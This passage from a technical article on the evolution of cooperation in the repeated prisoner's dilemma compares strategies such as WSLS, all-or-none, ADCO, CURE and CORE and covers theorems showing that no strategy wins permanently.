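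The symmetry constrains closed paths, along which the population repeatedly returns to its starting strategy, but doesn't show that any exist. A strategy is its own mirror image exactly when p_CC + p_DD = 1 and p_CD + p_DC = 1. A path that passes through two different strategies of this kind must be closed, because its continuation is the mirror image of the part between them. Such a cycle can't attract nearby populations, because the mirror images of their paths would then lead away from it, and it would have to repel them too. A closed path can attract nearby populations only if its mirror image is a separate closed path that repels those near it.

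Balabanova and colleagues also ruled out closed paths for counting strategies when b − c is small enough, except possibly very close to one edge of the cube. They split a player's payoff into the average of the two players' payoffs, which is proportional to b − c, and half the difference between them, which is proportional to b + c. Selection on the difference alone steadily lowers p_CC and p_DD, so a population can't return to where it started. When b − c is small, selection on the average is too weak to change this.

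Small mutations can still protect cooperation that already exists. With c/b = 0.95, a population using (1,0,0,p) resists ALLD only if p is at most about 0.053. A mutant that defects only occasionally gains c each time but then must wait for mutual cooperation to resume. LaPorte and colleagues' condition for local stability implies that this mutant has no advantage if p is at most 0.25. At p = 0.2, selection therefore favours ALLD but opposes a small decrease in p_CC. If all mutations were small, ALLD could not invade this population directly.

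### Learning instead of imitation

Wolfe and Plotkin studied players who follow their own payoff gradients instead of copying others. Each of 2,500 players starts with a random reactive strategy and plays everyone. All players then change their strategies slightly at the same time, each in the direction that raises its own average payoff fastest. Unlike in adaptive dynamics, players can have different strategies.

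With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the whole population ended up at ALLD when all players learned at the same speed, but approached GTFT when learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39. In both cases, forgiveness first collapsed to its minimum. When rates varied, slow learners who had started with a high p_C still had a high p_C at that point. There were enough of them to make reciprocity advantageous, so forgiveness recovered.

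Near GTFT, one player repeatedly began to exploit the others, who became less forgiving until exploiting them no longer benefited that player. These oscillations died down, and in a long simulation the population slowly approached GTFT. Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed populations at GTFT, in 500 simulations with varied learning rates and 500 with equal rates. The populations with varied rates always recovered, and the others never did. Wolfe and Plotkin contrast this with earlier models in which players imitate one another, new mutants keep arriving, and populations cycle indefinitely.

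The learners in the main simulations made no random changes, so they did not drift along the cooperative edge and set off another collapse. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because populations with equal learning rates also ended up close to GTFT when Wolfe and Plotkin added a little random noise to the learning steps.

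## Adding one longer-memory strategy to the grid

Large populations, frequent mutation and individual learning can all weaken the cycles. Zhang and colleagues instead left the evolutionary process unchanged and added one strategy, adaptive coordination (ADCO), to the 1,296 memory-one strategies. ADCO dominated the population more than 99% of the time. It is a more forgiving version of the all-or-none strategies, which extend WSLS to longer memories.

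### All-or-none strategies

An AoN_K player cooperates only if, in each of the last K rounds, both players cooperated or both defected. AoN_1 is WSLS. The name comes from *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014), a study of groups whose members decide whether to contribute to a common pool. In a group, an all-or-none player contributes only if everyone or no one contributed in the previous round.

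Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, extended the idea to any memory length. They required players to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, to return to it within K + 1 rounds of an error, and to defect for at least the next K rounds after their cooperation met with defection. They proved that any strategy meeting all three requirements plays like AoN_K when errors are rare. WSLS is the only memory-one strategy that meets them.

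A larger K deters defectors more strongly. Without errors, a steady defector earns T in the one round in which an AoN_K player cooperates, then P for K rounds of mutual defection, after which the AoN_K player tries again. The defector's average is (T + KP)/(K + 1), which is no more than R if

K ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

Hilbe and colleagues showed that under this condition no strategy of any memory length does better against AoN_K than AoN_K itself. With Axelrod's payoffs the condition is K ≥ 1, which WSLS (K = 1) just meets. Against AoN_3, a defector averages only 2 points per round. In the donation game the condition is K ≥ c/(b − c), so a game with b = 1.2c needs K of at least 5.

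Their simulations fit this condition. Among players who could use any memory-two strategy, cooperation rose sharply once b exceeded 1.5c, where AoN_2 becomes an equilibrium. Among memory-one players, it rose more gradually and became substantial only when b exceeded 2c. They also checked all 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies at an error rate of 1% and found 11 that sustain cooperation as strict equilibria. Eight of these play like AoN_1 or AoN_2, and the other three are versions of AoN_1 that react one round late.

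Deterring defectors doesn't require a long memory, since a GTFT player who forgives a defection with probability 1/(K + 1) deters ALLD as well as an AoN_K player does. But GTFT is open to indirect invasion through ALLC. AoN_K resists this because its players, like WSLS players, exploit ALLC players after an accidental defection.

The weakness of AoN_K is what an error does to two of its own users. A slip costs each of them half a point on average in the round itself, then 2 points in each of the K rounds of mutual defection that follow. At K = 3 that makes 6.5 points per slip, compared with 2.5 for WSLS. Let q be the chance that two players who intend the same move make the same move,

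q = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Two AoN_K players intend to cooperate only after K matching rounds in a row, so they intend to cooperate in a fraction q^K of rounds. At an error rate of 1%, Zhang and colleagues calculate an average payoff of 2.951 for two AoN_1 players, 2.876 for two AoN_3 players and 2.635 for two AoN_10 players.

Players with different values of K also have trouble cooperating with one another. After a slip, an AoN_2 player tries to cooperate again after two matching rounds, but an AoN_3 player is still defecting, so their moves don't match and both start counting again. At 1% errors, the AoN_3 player averages 2.475 and the AoN_2 player 1.269.

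When Zhang and colleagues let the fifty strategies from AoN_1 to AoN_50 compete, AoN_16 was the most abundant. They explain that players with a small K are easy to exploit, while those with a large K lose too much to errors. For instance, an AoN_10 player earns 2.985 against an AoN_1 player, who earns 0.535. More memory therefore helps an all-or-none player only up to a point. ADCO is meant to keep the long punishment without incurring its losses after every error.

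### How ADCO forgives a mistake

An ADCO player counts consecutive matching rounds. The player defects in states A_0 to A_(K−1), where the subscript is the count so far, and starts to cooperate on reaching A_K. The next t matching rounds move the player through A_K,1 and A_K,2 up to A_K,t, and further matches leave the player there.

A mismatch normally sends the player back to A_0 and K rounds of defection, as with AoN_K. But a mismatch in A_K,t sends the player back only to A_K. The player keeps cooperating but must see t more matching rounds before forgiving another mismatch. A smaller t makes ADCO more tolerant, and as t grows without limit, ADCO becomes AoN_K.

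In this sample game, Ann and Bob both use the version from the population contests, with K = 3 and t = 2. They are always in the same state because they see the same matches.

| Round | State before | Ann's and Bob's moves | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A_0 | D, D | A_1 |
| 2 | A_1 | D, D | A_2 |
| 3 | A_2 | D, D | A_3 |
| 4 | A_3 | C, C | A_3,1 |
| 5 | A_3,1 | C, C | A_3,2 |
| 6 | A_3,2 | C, D (Bob slips) | A_3 |
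| 7 | A_3 | C, C | A_3,1 |
| 8 | A_3,1 | C, D (Bob slips again) | A_0 |
| 9 to 11 | A_0 to A_2 | D, D each time | A_3 |
| 12 | A_3 | C, C | A_3,1 |

Bob's first slip has no consequences beyond round 6. His second comes too soon and leads to three rounds of mutual defection. Two AoN_3 players would have defected for three rounds after the first slip as well.

Zhang and colleagues' formulas imply that two ADCO players intend to cooperate in a share of rounds equal to

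q^K / (q^K + (1 − q^K)(1 − q^t))

At K = 3, t = 2 and 1% errors, this is 99.8%, compared with 94.2% for AoN_3. When both players intend to cooperate, about 2% of rounds are still mismatches, but only 4% of these are followed by a second mismatch within two rounds. Two ADCO players earn an average of 2.985 each, close to the 2.990 that two ALLC players earn.

The gain is larger in groups, where an error by any member breaks the match. In a group of 200 players with K = 5 and an error rate of 0.1%, the formulas give a cooperation rate of 37% for AoN_5 and 76% for ADCO with t = 1.

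### The two contests

Both contests used the same settings as the control run. In the first, ADCO joined the ten well-known memory-one strategies: ALLD, ALLC, TFT, WSLS, GRIM, the random player, GTFT with forgiveness probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, and two extortion strategies. The population used ADCO nearly 100% of the time, and the cooperation rate rose from about 83% to almost 100%.

In the second contest, ADCO competed with the grid's 1,296 memory-one strategies. It was no more likely than any other strategy to appear as a mutant, but it dominated the population more than 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quasi-cyclical dominance disappears.

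The grid's strategies can still replace one another as before whenever one of them displaces ADCO, but this now takes up less than 1% of the time.

The 99% figure also limits how well any grid strategy can do against ADCO. In the long run, other strategies must replace ADCO as often as ADCO replaces them. Since no takeover probability exceeds 1, ADCO's share can exceed 99% only if the 1,296 strategies' chances of taking over an ADCO population add up to less than 1/99. A single neutral mutant has a 1 in 100 chance, which is almost all of that total, so hardly any of the grid's strategies can be close to neutral. On average, at least 128,000 mutants must appear in an ADCO population before one takes over.

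### Why memory-one strategies fail to displace ADCO

Zhang and colleagues give equations for ADCO's payoffs against any memory-one strategy. The table applies them to five rivals under the contest settings, with average payoffs and the fixation formula used earlier. These figures are new calculations and are not in their paper.

| Rival | ADCO's payoff against it | Its payoff against ADCO | Its payoff against itself | Chance that one ADCO player takes over from it | Chance that one such player takes over from ADCO |
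|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.786 | 1.993 | 1.030 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| ALLC | 4.921 | 0.069 | 2.990 | 1 in 1.2 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁵ |
| WSLS | 2.984 | 0.560 | 2.951 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 10⁵⁴ |
| (1,0,0,0.6) | 2.738 | 2.298 | 2.878 | 1 in 81 | 1 in 6 × 10¹³ |
| GTFT, x = 0.2 | 2.783 | 2.628 | 2.952 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 6 million |

Every rival earns much less against ADCO players than the 2.985 that ADCO players earn against one another. ALLD earns a full point less because it exploits an ADCO player only about once in four rounds. Zhang and colleagues found a tipping point between ADCO and ALLD in infinite populations, and there is also one in finite populations. In a population of 100, ADCO players earn more than the defectors once there are 22 of them, whereas (1,0,0,0.6) players need 52. This low threshold is why ADCO can sometimes enter a population of defectors directly.

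ADCO's tolerance only delays its exploitation of ALLC. Two mismatches close together send an ADCO player back to A_0, where it defects while the ALLC player cooperates. Each such round is another mismatch, which keeps the ADCO player in A_0. It leaves only after three accidental matches in a row, which take about 130,000 rounds on average to occur, while a spell of cooperation between the two lasts only about 1,300 rounds. ALLC therefore cannot spread by drift, so ALLD cannot displace ADCO in the way it displaces GTFT.

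This protection depends partly on assuming an infinitely long game. If two players began in A_3,2 and played only 200 rounds, an ALLC player would usually do as well as an ADCO player, and drift would be possible again. If every game began in A_0, the exploitation would start in the first round.

GTFT comes closest to displacing ADCO. GTFT players lose to ADCO players mainly because they retaliate at the wrong moment. If an ADCO player defects by mistake, the GTFT player usually defects in the next round, and this second mismatch sends the ADCO player back to A_0. Recovery takes three rounds of mutual defection, which the GTFT player interrupts by forgiving too early in about half of the attempts. Even so, ADCO's advantage over GTFT is mostly in resisting invasion rather than in invading. A single ADCO mutant in a GTFT population does worse than a neutral mutant, but it is still about 12,000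 times as likely to take over as a single GTFT mutant in an ADCO population.

### Frequent mutation

Zhang and colleagues also simulated the contest with ten classic strategies at higher mutation rates, setting μ to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Without ADCO, the most common strategy was GTFT with x = 0.2 at the lowest rate and the random player at the two higher rates. With ADCO, nearly the whole population used it at all three rates.

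In the grid contest at μ = 0.1, ADCO's average share was close to 80%. This is a strong result for such a high rate, because one learner in ten switches to a random strategy, which is almost never ADCO. Even a strategy that the other players copied at every opportunity could average only about 89%.

These checks show that ADCO's success doesn't depend on mutants arriving one at a time. They used the same list of rivals, so they don't test ADCO against new kinds of opponents.

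### Exploiting the tolerance

A player who knows the rule can take advantage of it. Suppose that an ADCO player with K = 3 and t = 2 is in A_3,2 and nobody makes errors. The co-player defects once and earns 5. The ADCO player moves to A_3 and keeps cooperating, so the co-player cooperates twice, earning 3 each time, until the ADCO player is back in A_3,2. By repeating C, C, D, the co-player averages

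(3 + 3 + 5)/3 = 11/3

or about 3.67, while the ADCO player averages 2. Two ADCO players would earn 3 each, so ADCO is not a best reply to itself and doesn't form a Nash equilibrium. For the same reason, it is not a partner strategy.

The idea is old. According to the documentation of the Axelrod Python library, Craig Feathers entered a program called Tranquilizer in Robert Axelrod's second tournament. With a cooperative co-player, it cooperated for the first dozen or two moves, then defected once, and defected more often if the co-player kept cooperating. It never defected twice in a row as long as it averaged at least 2.25 points per move.

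Zhang and colleagues concede that players can exploit ADCO in this way. They reply that an exploiter needs at least as much information about past rounds as an ADCO player uses, that a higher K makes exploitation harder, and that no strategy in their contests could do it. The last point is correct, so their contests could not test ADCO's main weakness.

The argument about K is weaker. The cycle C, C, D never takes the ADCO player below A_K, so without errors K makes no difference to the exploiter's profit. For any t, the exploiter averages

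(tR + T)/(t + 1)

which is always above R. Errors do give K some effect, because after a badly timed one the exploiter has to sit through K rounds of mutual defection. At 1% errors, an exploiter who always knows the ADCO player's state averages 3.53 at K = 3 and 3.30 at K = 10. Both are well above what ADCO players earn from one another, which is 2.99 and 2.97. Raising t is more effective, but it also makes ADCO less forgiving. In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, Zhang and colleagues closed the gap in a later strategy, CORE, whose users reset their count to zero whenever a co-player exploits them.

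### Exploiters with little memory

A memory-one player cannot count two rounds of cooperation before defecting, but it can approximate the C, C, D pattern by defecting at random after mutual cooperation and then cooperating again in the next round. This requires p_CC just below 1 and p_DC = 1. The grid contains no such strategy, but Nowak's way of drawing mutants would sometimes produce one.

A player using (0.98, 0, 1, 0.35), for example, defects about once in 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, usually when the ADCO player is in A_3,2, so each defection gains 2 points. About one time in 50, the next defection comes too soon, and the player loses about 45 points over the some 24 rounds the two take to restore cooperation. Without errors, the gains slightly exceed the losses. Solving Zhang and colleagues' equations gives the player an average of 3.02, compared with the 3 that ADCO players earn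 from one another.

The advantage disappears once the error rate exceeds about 0.05%. Because p_CD is 0, this player answers an ADCO player's accidental defection with another defection, and this second mismatch ends the cooperation. At the contests' error rate of 1%, the player averages about 2.65, a third of a point less than the residents. The missing values of p_CC therefore matter when errors are very rare, but this example gives no reason to doubt the result at 1%.

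The value of t matters more. Zhang and colleagues used t = 1 when they tested ADCO against one classic strategy at a time, and t = 2 in the population contests. With t = 1, one matching round restores the ADCO player's tolerance. Without errors, a co-player can therefore average a payoff of 4 by alternating between cooperation and defection, and some memory-one strategies on the grid do this.

At 1% errors, the memory-one strategy (0, 0, 1, 0.4) earns more than ADCO with K = 3 and t = 1 in every mixture of the two. Its users average 3.44 against ADCO players, who earn 2.99 from one another. They also average 2.45 against each other, while an ADCO player earns only 1.63 from them. A single mutant using this strategy would take over an ADCO population more than one time in three. With t = 1, ADCO could therefore have held the population for at most about 73% of the time, and probably much less.

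At t = 2, two rounds of memory are enough for an exploiter. One such player follows TFT, except that it defects after two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation and tosses a coin after two consecutive rounds of mutual defection. The first exception produces the C, C, D pattern. The second gives the player a one-in-four chance per attempt of defecting and then cooperating at the right moments to restore cooperation after an error.

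By the same kind of calculation, this player averages about 3.2 against ADCO at the contests' error rate of 1%, more than the residents' 2.985. The exploiters earn about 2.4 from one another, while an ADCO player earns about 2.0 from them, so they keep their advantage as they spread. Press and Dyson proved that a second round of memory cannot help a lone mutant against a memory-one resident, but ADCO's behaviour depends on more than the last round.

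One such mutant has about a one-in-five chance of taking over a population of 100 ADCO players. If its strategy were added to the grid contest as the 1,298th, ADCO's share could not exceed about 82%, regardless of the other strategies. The population's average payoff would also fall from 2.99 to about 2.4 each time the exploiters took over.

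## Other strategies proposed to end the cycles, and the limits of any such strategy

A single well-chosen rival can displace ADCO, and most other strategies that researchers have proposed as lasting winners can be displaced too. Each new strategy since 1993 removed a weakness of earlier ones but had its own, which appeared under other payoffs or against other rivals. Game theorists have also proved that, when nobody makes errors, a rich enough set of strategies has no lasting winner.

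### Win-stay, lose-shift

In 1993, Nowak and Sigmund reported simulations in which many probabilistic strategies competed under mutation and selection, and WSLS unexpectedly succeeded. WSLS players recover quickly from errors, and they exploit ALLC so heavily that ALLC can't spread by drift. With Axelrod's payoffs and 1% errors, an ALLC player averages 1.52 against WSLS players, while they average 2.95 against one another.

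How well WSLS resists steady defectors depends on the payoffs. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in iterated prisoner's dilemma games*, found that WSLS stably dominates larger populations when 2R > T + P, a condition that Axelrod's payoffs just fail to meet. In the donation game, the condition becomes b > 2c.

Even when the condition holds, WSLS has trouble becoming established. Hilbe and colleagues had WSLS compete only with ALLD in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and the population mostly defected, whatever its size. With rare errors, WSLS players earn 2 from each other and −0.5 from a defector, who earns 1.5 from them. With these payoffs, the terms containing the population size N cancel in the formula for the ratio of the two strategies' fixation probabilities, leaving e^(−2β). At β = 1, the population therefore consists of WSLS players 12% of the time,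 for any N.

Adding TFT reverses the result. In a population of 100, one TFT mutant in 13 takes over from ALLD, and one WSLS mutant in 13 then takes over from TFT. WSLS takes over directly from ALLD only once in 16 million attempts. ALLD replaces WSLS about once in 2 million attempts, so with these three strategies the population plays WSLS more than 99.99% of the time. WSLS can therefore nearly end the cycles if players give up little enough by cooperating and another strategy first replaces the defectors.

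### Extortion as a stage in the cycle

Zero-determinant strategies, which enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, attracted attention because some of them guarantee their user a payoff at least as high as the opponent's. This guarantee helps little in a population, because two extortioners earn only P against each other, and an equalizer gives other equalizers the same low payoff it gives everyone else.

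Adami and Hintze also found that such strategies are unstable under mutation. Their equalizer averages 2.125 against the cooperative strategy (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42), while players of the cooperative strategy average 2.11 against each other. All opponents of the equalizer earn 2, so without mutation it should win. But when they started populations of 1,024 players with the equalizer and let the four probabilities mutate, the lineages evolved towards the cooperative strategy within about 500 generations. Most mutants of an equalizer are not equalizers, and they do poorly against other defecting strategies.

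Players who could recognize their own kind could cooperate with each other and use a zero-determinant strategy only against outsiders. This would avoid the low payoffs that zero-determinant players get against each other. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because outsiders would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

Extortion can still help a population escape from defection. An extortioner earns as much as a defector in any mixture of the two, so a single extortioner can take over a population of N players by drift, with probability 1/N. WSLS players then outperform extortioners in any population larger than χ + 1, where χ is the extortion factor. With N = 100, χ = 2 and the donation game above, about one WSLS mutant in three takes over. Hilbe and colleagues found that TFT helps slightly more than extortion does. Two TFT players are enough to earn more than the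 defectors around them, while extortioners never do.

When mutants could use any memory-one strategy, extortioners were more common than expected by chance only in very small populations, of up to about ten players. Players don't play against themselves, so a strategy's poor results against copies of itself count for less in a small population, and not at all in a population of two.

Extortion can also last if extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each playing with its own 20 symbionts. When both sides evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times as fast as the hosts, they adapted to their hosts by cooperating, and the hosts came to extort them. The hosts' surplus was eventually more than ten times the symbionts'.

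Extortion is only temporary within a single population. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) describes a cycle in which extortioners help a population move from selfish strategies to "compliant" ones, whose users never earn more than their co-players. Altruists then undermine the compliant strategies, which allows selfish players to return.

### Generous zero-determinant strategies

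Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that some compliant strategies, which they call generous, resist every possible mutant under weak selection. As before, let A be what mutants earn from each other, B what residents earn from mutants, C what mutants earn from residents, and D what residents earn from each other. Selection doesn't favour the mutant if

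(N − 2)A + (2N − 1)C ≤ (N + 1)B + 2(N − 2)D

Generous residents earn R from each other, so D = R. Mutants can't earn more than R from each other, however long their memory, because no pair can average more than 2R in total. In the worst case for the residents A is also R, and the condition becomes

(R − C) ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1) × (R − B)

When a mutant meets a resident, the mutant must therefore lose at least about half as much as the resident does, relative to mutual cooperation. A generous zero-determinant strategy can guarantee this because it fixes the ratio of the two losses.

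For GTFT, this sets a stricter limit on forgiveness than deterring defectors does. If b = 3 and c = 1, the limit in a population of 100 falls from two-thirds of defections to about 28%. At that level, a defector playing against GTFT averages 0.84 points, which is 1.16 less than the 2 points each player gets when both cooperate. The GTFT player gets 2.28 less than those 2 points.

WSLS doesn't meet the condition. Against ALLD, a WSLS player falls short by 2.5 and the defector by only 0.5. ALLD still does badly because defectors earn nothing from each other. However, Stewart and Plotkin identified another strategy that selection favours in a WSLS population.

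In their simulations with uniformly drawn mutants, large populations spent more than 100 times as long within 0.05 of the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. That region fills only about 0.1% of the cube, so populations were there roughly a tenth of the time. Without errors, however, ALLC can still drift in.

### CURE: keeping a balance of defections

*Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a strategy that uses the whole history of the game. A player using cumulative reciprocity (CURE) tracks how many more times the co-player has defected than the player has. The player cooperates if this difference is at most a tolerance Δ, and otherwise defects.

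Suppose Ann and Bob both use CURE with Δ = 1 and Bob defects by accident. Ann's count rises to 1, which she tolerates, so both keep cooperating. If Bob slips again before Ann does, her count reaches 2. She defects once, which brings the count back to 1, and cooperation resumes. Against ALLD, a CURE player cooperates for the first few rounds and then, apart from mistakes, defects.

A CURE player's long-run payoff always equals the co-player's. Each defection that the other player doesn't match creates a payoff gap of T − S, but CURE keeps the number of unmatched defections from growing in proportion to the length of the game. TFT also enforces equal payoffs, but CURE copes much better with errors. With Axelrod's payoffs and 1% errors, Li and colleagues' formula gives a payoff of 2.987 for two CURE players with Δ = 1, compared with 2.25 for two TFT players.

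CURE is vulnerable because its players never exploit ALLC. An ALLC player earns 2.990 against CURE players, slightly more than CURE players earn from one another. In a CURE population of 100 with β = 1, about one ALLC mutant in 90 takes over, and ALLD can then displace ALLC. If only these three strategies compete and mutations are rare, CURE holds the population 89% of the time, ALLD 10% and ALLC 1%. The shares are almost exactly the same when TFT replaces CURE and there are no errors, so CURE solves TFT's problem with errors but does not end the cycle.

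Li and colleagues got more favourable results in their own simulations, which added CURE to 14,641 memory-one strategies, with 11 values for each probability. Without CURE, several strategies similar to GTFT ended up coexisting. With CURE, the great majority of players used it, whether or not new mutants appeared. But the model has an infinite population, so it leaves out the random drift that helps ALLC spread in a finite one.

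The most common strategy also depended on R, the reward for mutual cooperation. With the other payoffs at Axelrod's values, CURE was most common when R was below 3.625, where cooperation is hard to sustain. GTFT-like strategies were most common when R was between 3.625 and 3.675, and WSLS above that.

Li and colleagues also had 172 people play for at least 20 rounds, half of them in games where 10% of moves were reversed. In these games, CURE with Δ = 3 was the only one of eight strategies that predicted all of the first 20 decisions for a substantial number of players. But the players could see before each decision how often both had cooperated so far, which made a running balance unusually easy to follow.

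### CORE: counting matches and punishing exploitation

Zhang and colleagues designed coordinated reciprocity (CORE) to resist both defectors and the drift towards ALLC. A CORE player keeps a consistency index θ, which starts at 0 and can rise to a threshold θ*. The player cooperates only when θ equals θ*.

| Index before the round | If the moves match | If the moves differ |
|---|---|---|
| Below θ* | Rises by 1 | Falls by 1, but not below 0 |
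| At θ* | Stays at θ* | Resets to 0 |

An ADCO player tolerates a mismatch once cooperation is well established, but a CORE player never does, so nobody can profit by defecting against it every third round. With Axelrod's payoffs and θ* = 3, a player who defects once against a CORE player gains 2 points and then loses 6 over three rounds of mutual defection.

A steady defector earns the same average against CORE as against AoN_K with K = θ*. CORE therefore deters defectors in the donation game under the same condition:

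θ* ≥ c/(b − c)

Zhang and colleagues show that this condition also makes CORE an equilibrium.

If a second mismatch occurs during the recovery, an AoN_K player goes back to the start, while a CORE player loses only one step. This difference has little effect on how often two players with the same threshold intend to cooperate. At θ* = 10 and 1% errors, two CORE players intend to cooperate in 83% of rounds, and two AoN_10 players in 82%.

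It matters much more when the thresholds differ. Suppose Ann has a threshold of 2 and Bob has a threshold of 3, and both start from 0. After two rounds of mutual defection, Ann cooperates but Bob still defects. Her index resets to 0, while his falls from 2 to 1. Two more rounds of mutual defection bring their indices to 2 and 3, so both cooperate from the sixth round on. An AoN_3 player in Bob's place would also reset to 0 and remain one round behind Ann.

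The following figures compare four of the proposed strategies under the grid contest's settings (Axelrod's payoffs, 1% errors, N = 100 and β = 1). The values for WSLS, CURE and CORE are new calculations from the published rules.

| Strategy | Payoff of two such players | ALLC's payoff against it | ALLD's payoff against it | Chance that one such player takes over from ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 2.951 | 1.515 | 2.985 | 1 in 2 × 10¹³ |
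| CURE, Δ = 1 | 2.987 | 2.990 | 1.030 | 1 in 10 |
| ADCO, K = 3, t = 2 | 2.985 | 0.069 | 1.993 | 1 in 330 |
| CORE, θ* = 3 | 2.876 | 0.041 | 1.998 | 1 in 460 |

Of the four strategies, CURE enters a defecting population most easily, and it is the only one that ALLC can invade. CORE scores about a tenth of a point less per round than ADCO because its players punish every accidental defection, but it resists the exploiters that can take advantage of ADCO.

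When only CURE and CORE compete, CURE has a slight advantage. Zhang and colleagues found that CORE takes over when ALLC is added, because ALLC spreads among CURE players and CORE players then exploit ALLC. This process, indirect invasion, also brings down generous strategies.

### How strong the tests of CORE were

Zhang and colleagues tested CORE in a donation game with b/c = 1.2, first against the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and then against the 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies. Mutations were rare, and the population started with ALLD. Without CORE, cooperation stayed low in both contests. It rose sharply when they added CORE with a threshold of 8 or more, even in the larger contest, where CORE was one of 65,537 strategies.

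The equilibrium condition requires only θ* ≥ 5 in this game, but at 5 it holds with no margin. At an error rate of 1%, with b = 1.2 and c = 1, two CORE players with a threshold of 5 average 0.180 each, while an ALLD player averages 0.195 against them. At a threshold of 8, the averages are 0.170 and 0.131. However, when Zhang and colleagues let CORE strategies with thresholds from 1 to 50 compete, an intermediate threshold was the most common at every benefit they tried.

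Setting b/c = 1.2 made these contests easier for CORE to win. At that ratio, no deterministic strategy with one or two rounds of memory can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium, so CORE faced no stable cooperative competitor. Some probabilistic memory-one strategies can, including GTFT with a forgiveness probability of at most 1/6, but the contests did not include them.

In a third, more varied test, Zhang and colleagues pitted CORE against more than 200 strategies from the Axelrod Python library, some of them produced by machine learning. CORE consistently did best when b was at least 1.4. However, people wrote or trained the library's strategies for other purposes, so probably few of them were designed to undermine CORE.

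### Why a rich enough set has no final winner

In a 1987 paper, Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the game is likely enough to continue. Their proof relies on two mutant strategies appearing together.

Tit-for-two-tats gains on TFT as long as mutation keeps supplying a few players of suspicious TFT, which opens with defection. Without errors, TFT and tit-for-two-tats players always cooperate with each other and among themselves, so they earn the same. But a TFT player and a suspicious TFT player take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 with Axelrod's payoffs. A tit-for-two-tats player ignores the opening defection, so both players cooperate from the second round and average 3.

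The same approach works against any other pure strategy. Two residents playing each other always produce the same sequence of moves, so they never use their rules for other histories. One mutant can differ from the residents only in its response to one of these other histories. A second mutant produces that history and rewards the different response.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a stronger result from their earlier work. If the game is long enough, an indirect invasion can destabilize any Nash equilibrium, whether its players cooperate or defect. For example, suspicious TFT players always defect against ALLD players and each other, so their share of an ALLD population can grow by drift. A player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the co-player can establish cooperation with suspicious TFT players.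 With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and a 75% chance of another round, this strategy can invade once suspicious TFT makes up 26% of the population.

To check whether such invasions happen in practice, García and van Veelen simulated strategies as finite automata, which are simple machines whose current state determines their move. Mutations could add or delete a state, change its move, or change which state follows it, with no limit on the number of states. Cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the departures from equilibria in populations above 500 players, and up to 100% at 1,000.

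AoN_K, ADCO and CORE can be written as finite automata, so they belong to this set. CURE can't, because its count has no upper limit, but the theorem still covers it because it applies to every deterministic rule that assigns a move to each history. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies can't end the cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how mutants arise.

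Neither theorem contradicts the contests that ADCO and CORE won, because the theorems require a much richer set of strategies than the contests used. A fixed list of 1,297 strategies may not include the mutants that would undermine the winner.

### How far errors rescue stability

Boyd gave the main reply in the 1989 paper *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. If players make errors, every history eventually occurs, even between two residents. A mutant that responds differently to any history then generally earns a different payoff, so exact ties become rare. A resident strategy can earn strictly more against itself than any mutant earns against it, which makes it evolutionarily stable. WSLS is an example in the donation game with b > 2c.

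In a finite population, though, a tiny disadvantage does little to stop a mutant from taking over. For example, AoN_3 and CORE with θ* = 3 respond differently only when a second mismatch interrupts the last round of a recovery. With Axelrod's payoffs and 1% errors, this happens about once in 2,700 rounds. An AoN_3 mutant among CORE players therefore earns about 0.0015 less per round than they do. In a population of 100 with β = 1, it takes over about as often as a neutral mutant.

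Errors thus turn many neutral mutants into nearly neutral ones. This protects larger populations more, because selection acts more reliably on small differences in them. The protection also depends on the error rate, since a mutant that differs only after three errors in a row loses payoff roughly in proportion to ε³.

### Evidence that longer memory helps

If no strategy can win for good, longer memory might still raise the average level of cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* examined this in 2025 by comparing whole sets of strategies. It asks how large b/c must be for a population to cooperate more than half of the time when selection is weak and mutations are rare. The threshold is

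b/c = (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L)

where τ depends on who interacts with whom and L depends on the available strategies, the error rate and the chance of another round. If everyone interacts with everyone else, τ is −(N − 1), and the threshold approaches L as the population grows.

For infinitely long games without errors, L is 5 for the four deterministic reactive strategies and about 2.2 for the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. In a well-mixed population of 100, cooperation therefore exceeds one half when b/c is above 5.3 for the reactive strategies and above 2.25 for the memory-one strategies. L falls further as players remember more rounds, so longer memory makes cooperation possible at lower benefits. This supports the view that the Press–Dyson result about a single opponent doesn't carry over to populations.

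When games are short, players with longer memories have too little history to use, and shorter memory can be better. Errors also weaken the benefits of repetition. For deterministic reactive strategies, any error rate above zero makes L infinite, so repetition no longer helps cooperation. For deterministic memory-one strategies, L becomes negative when errors are frequent enough, and repetition then makes cooperation harder.

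These thresholds describe averages over all residents, weighted by how long each stays resident. They don't measure how often residents change or whether the changes form a cycle. A set of longer-memory strategies can therefore produce more cooperation even if every strategy in it is eventually replaced.

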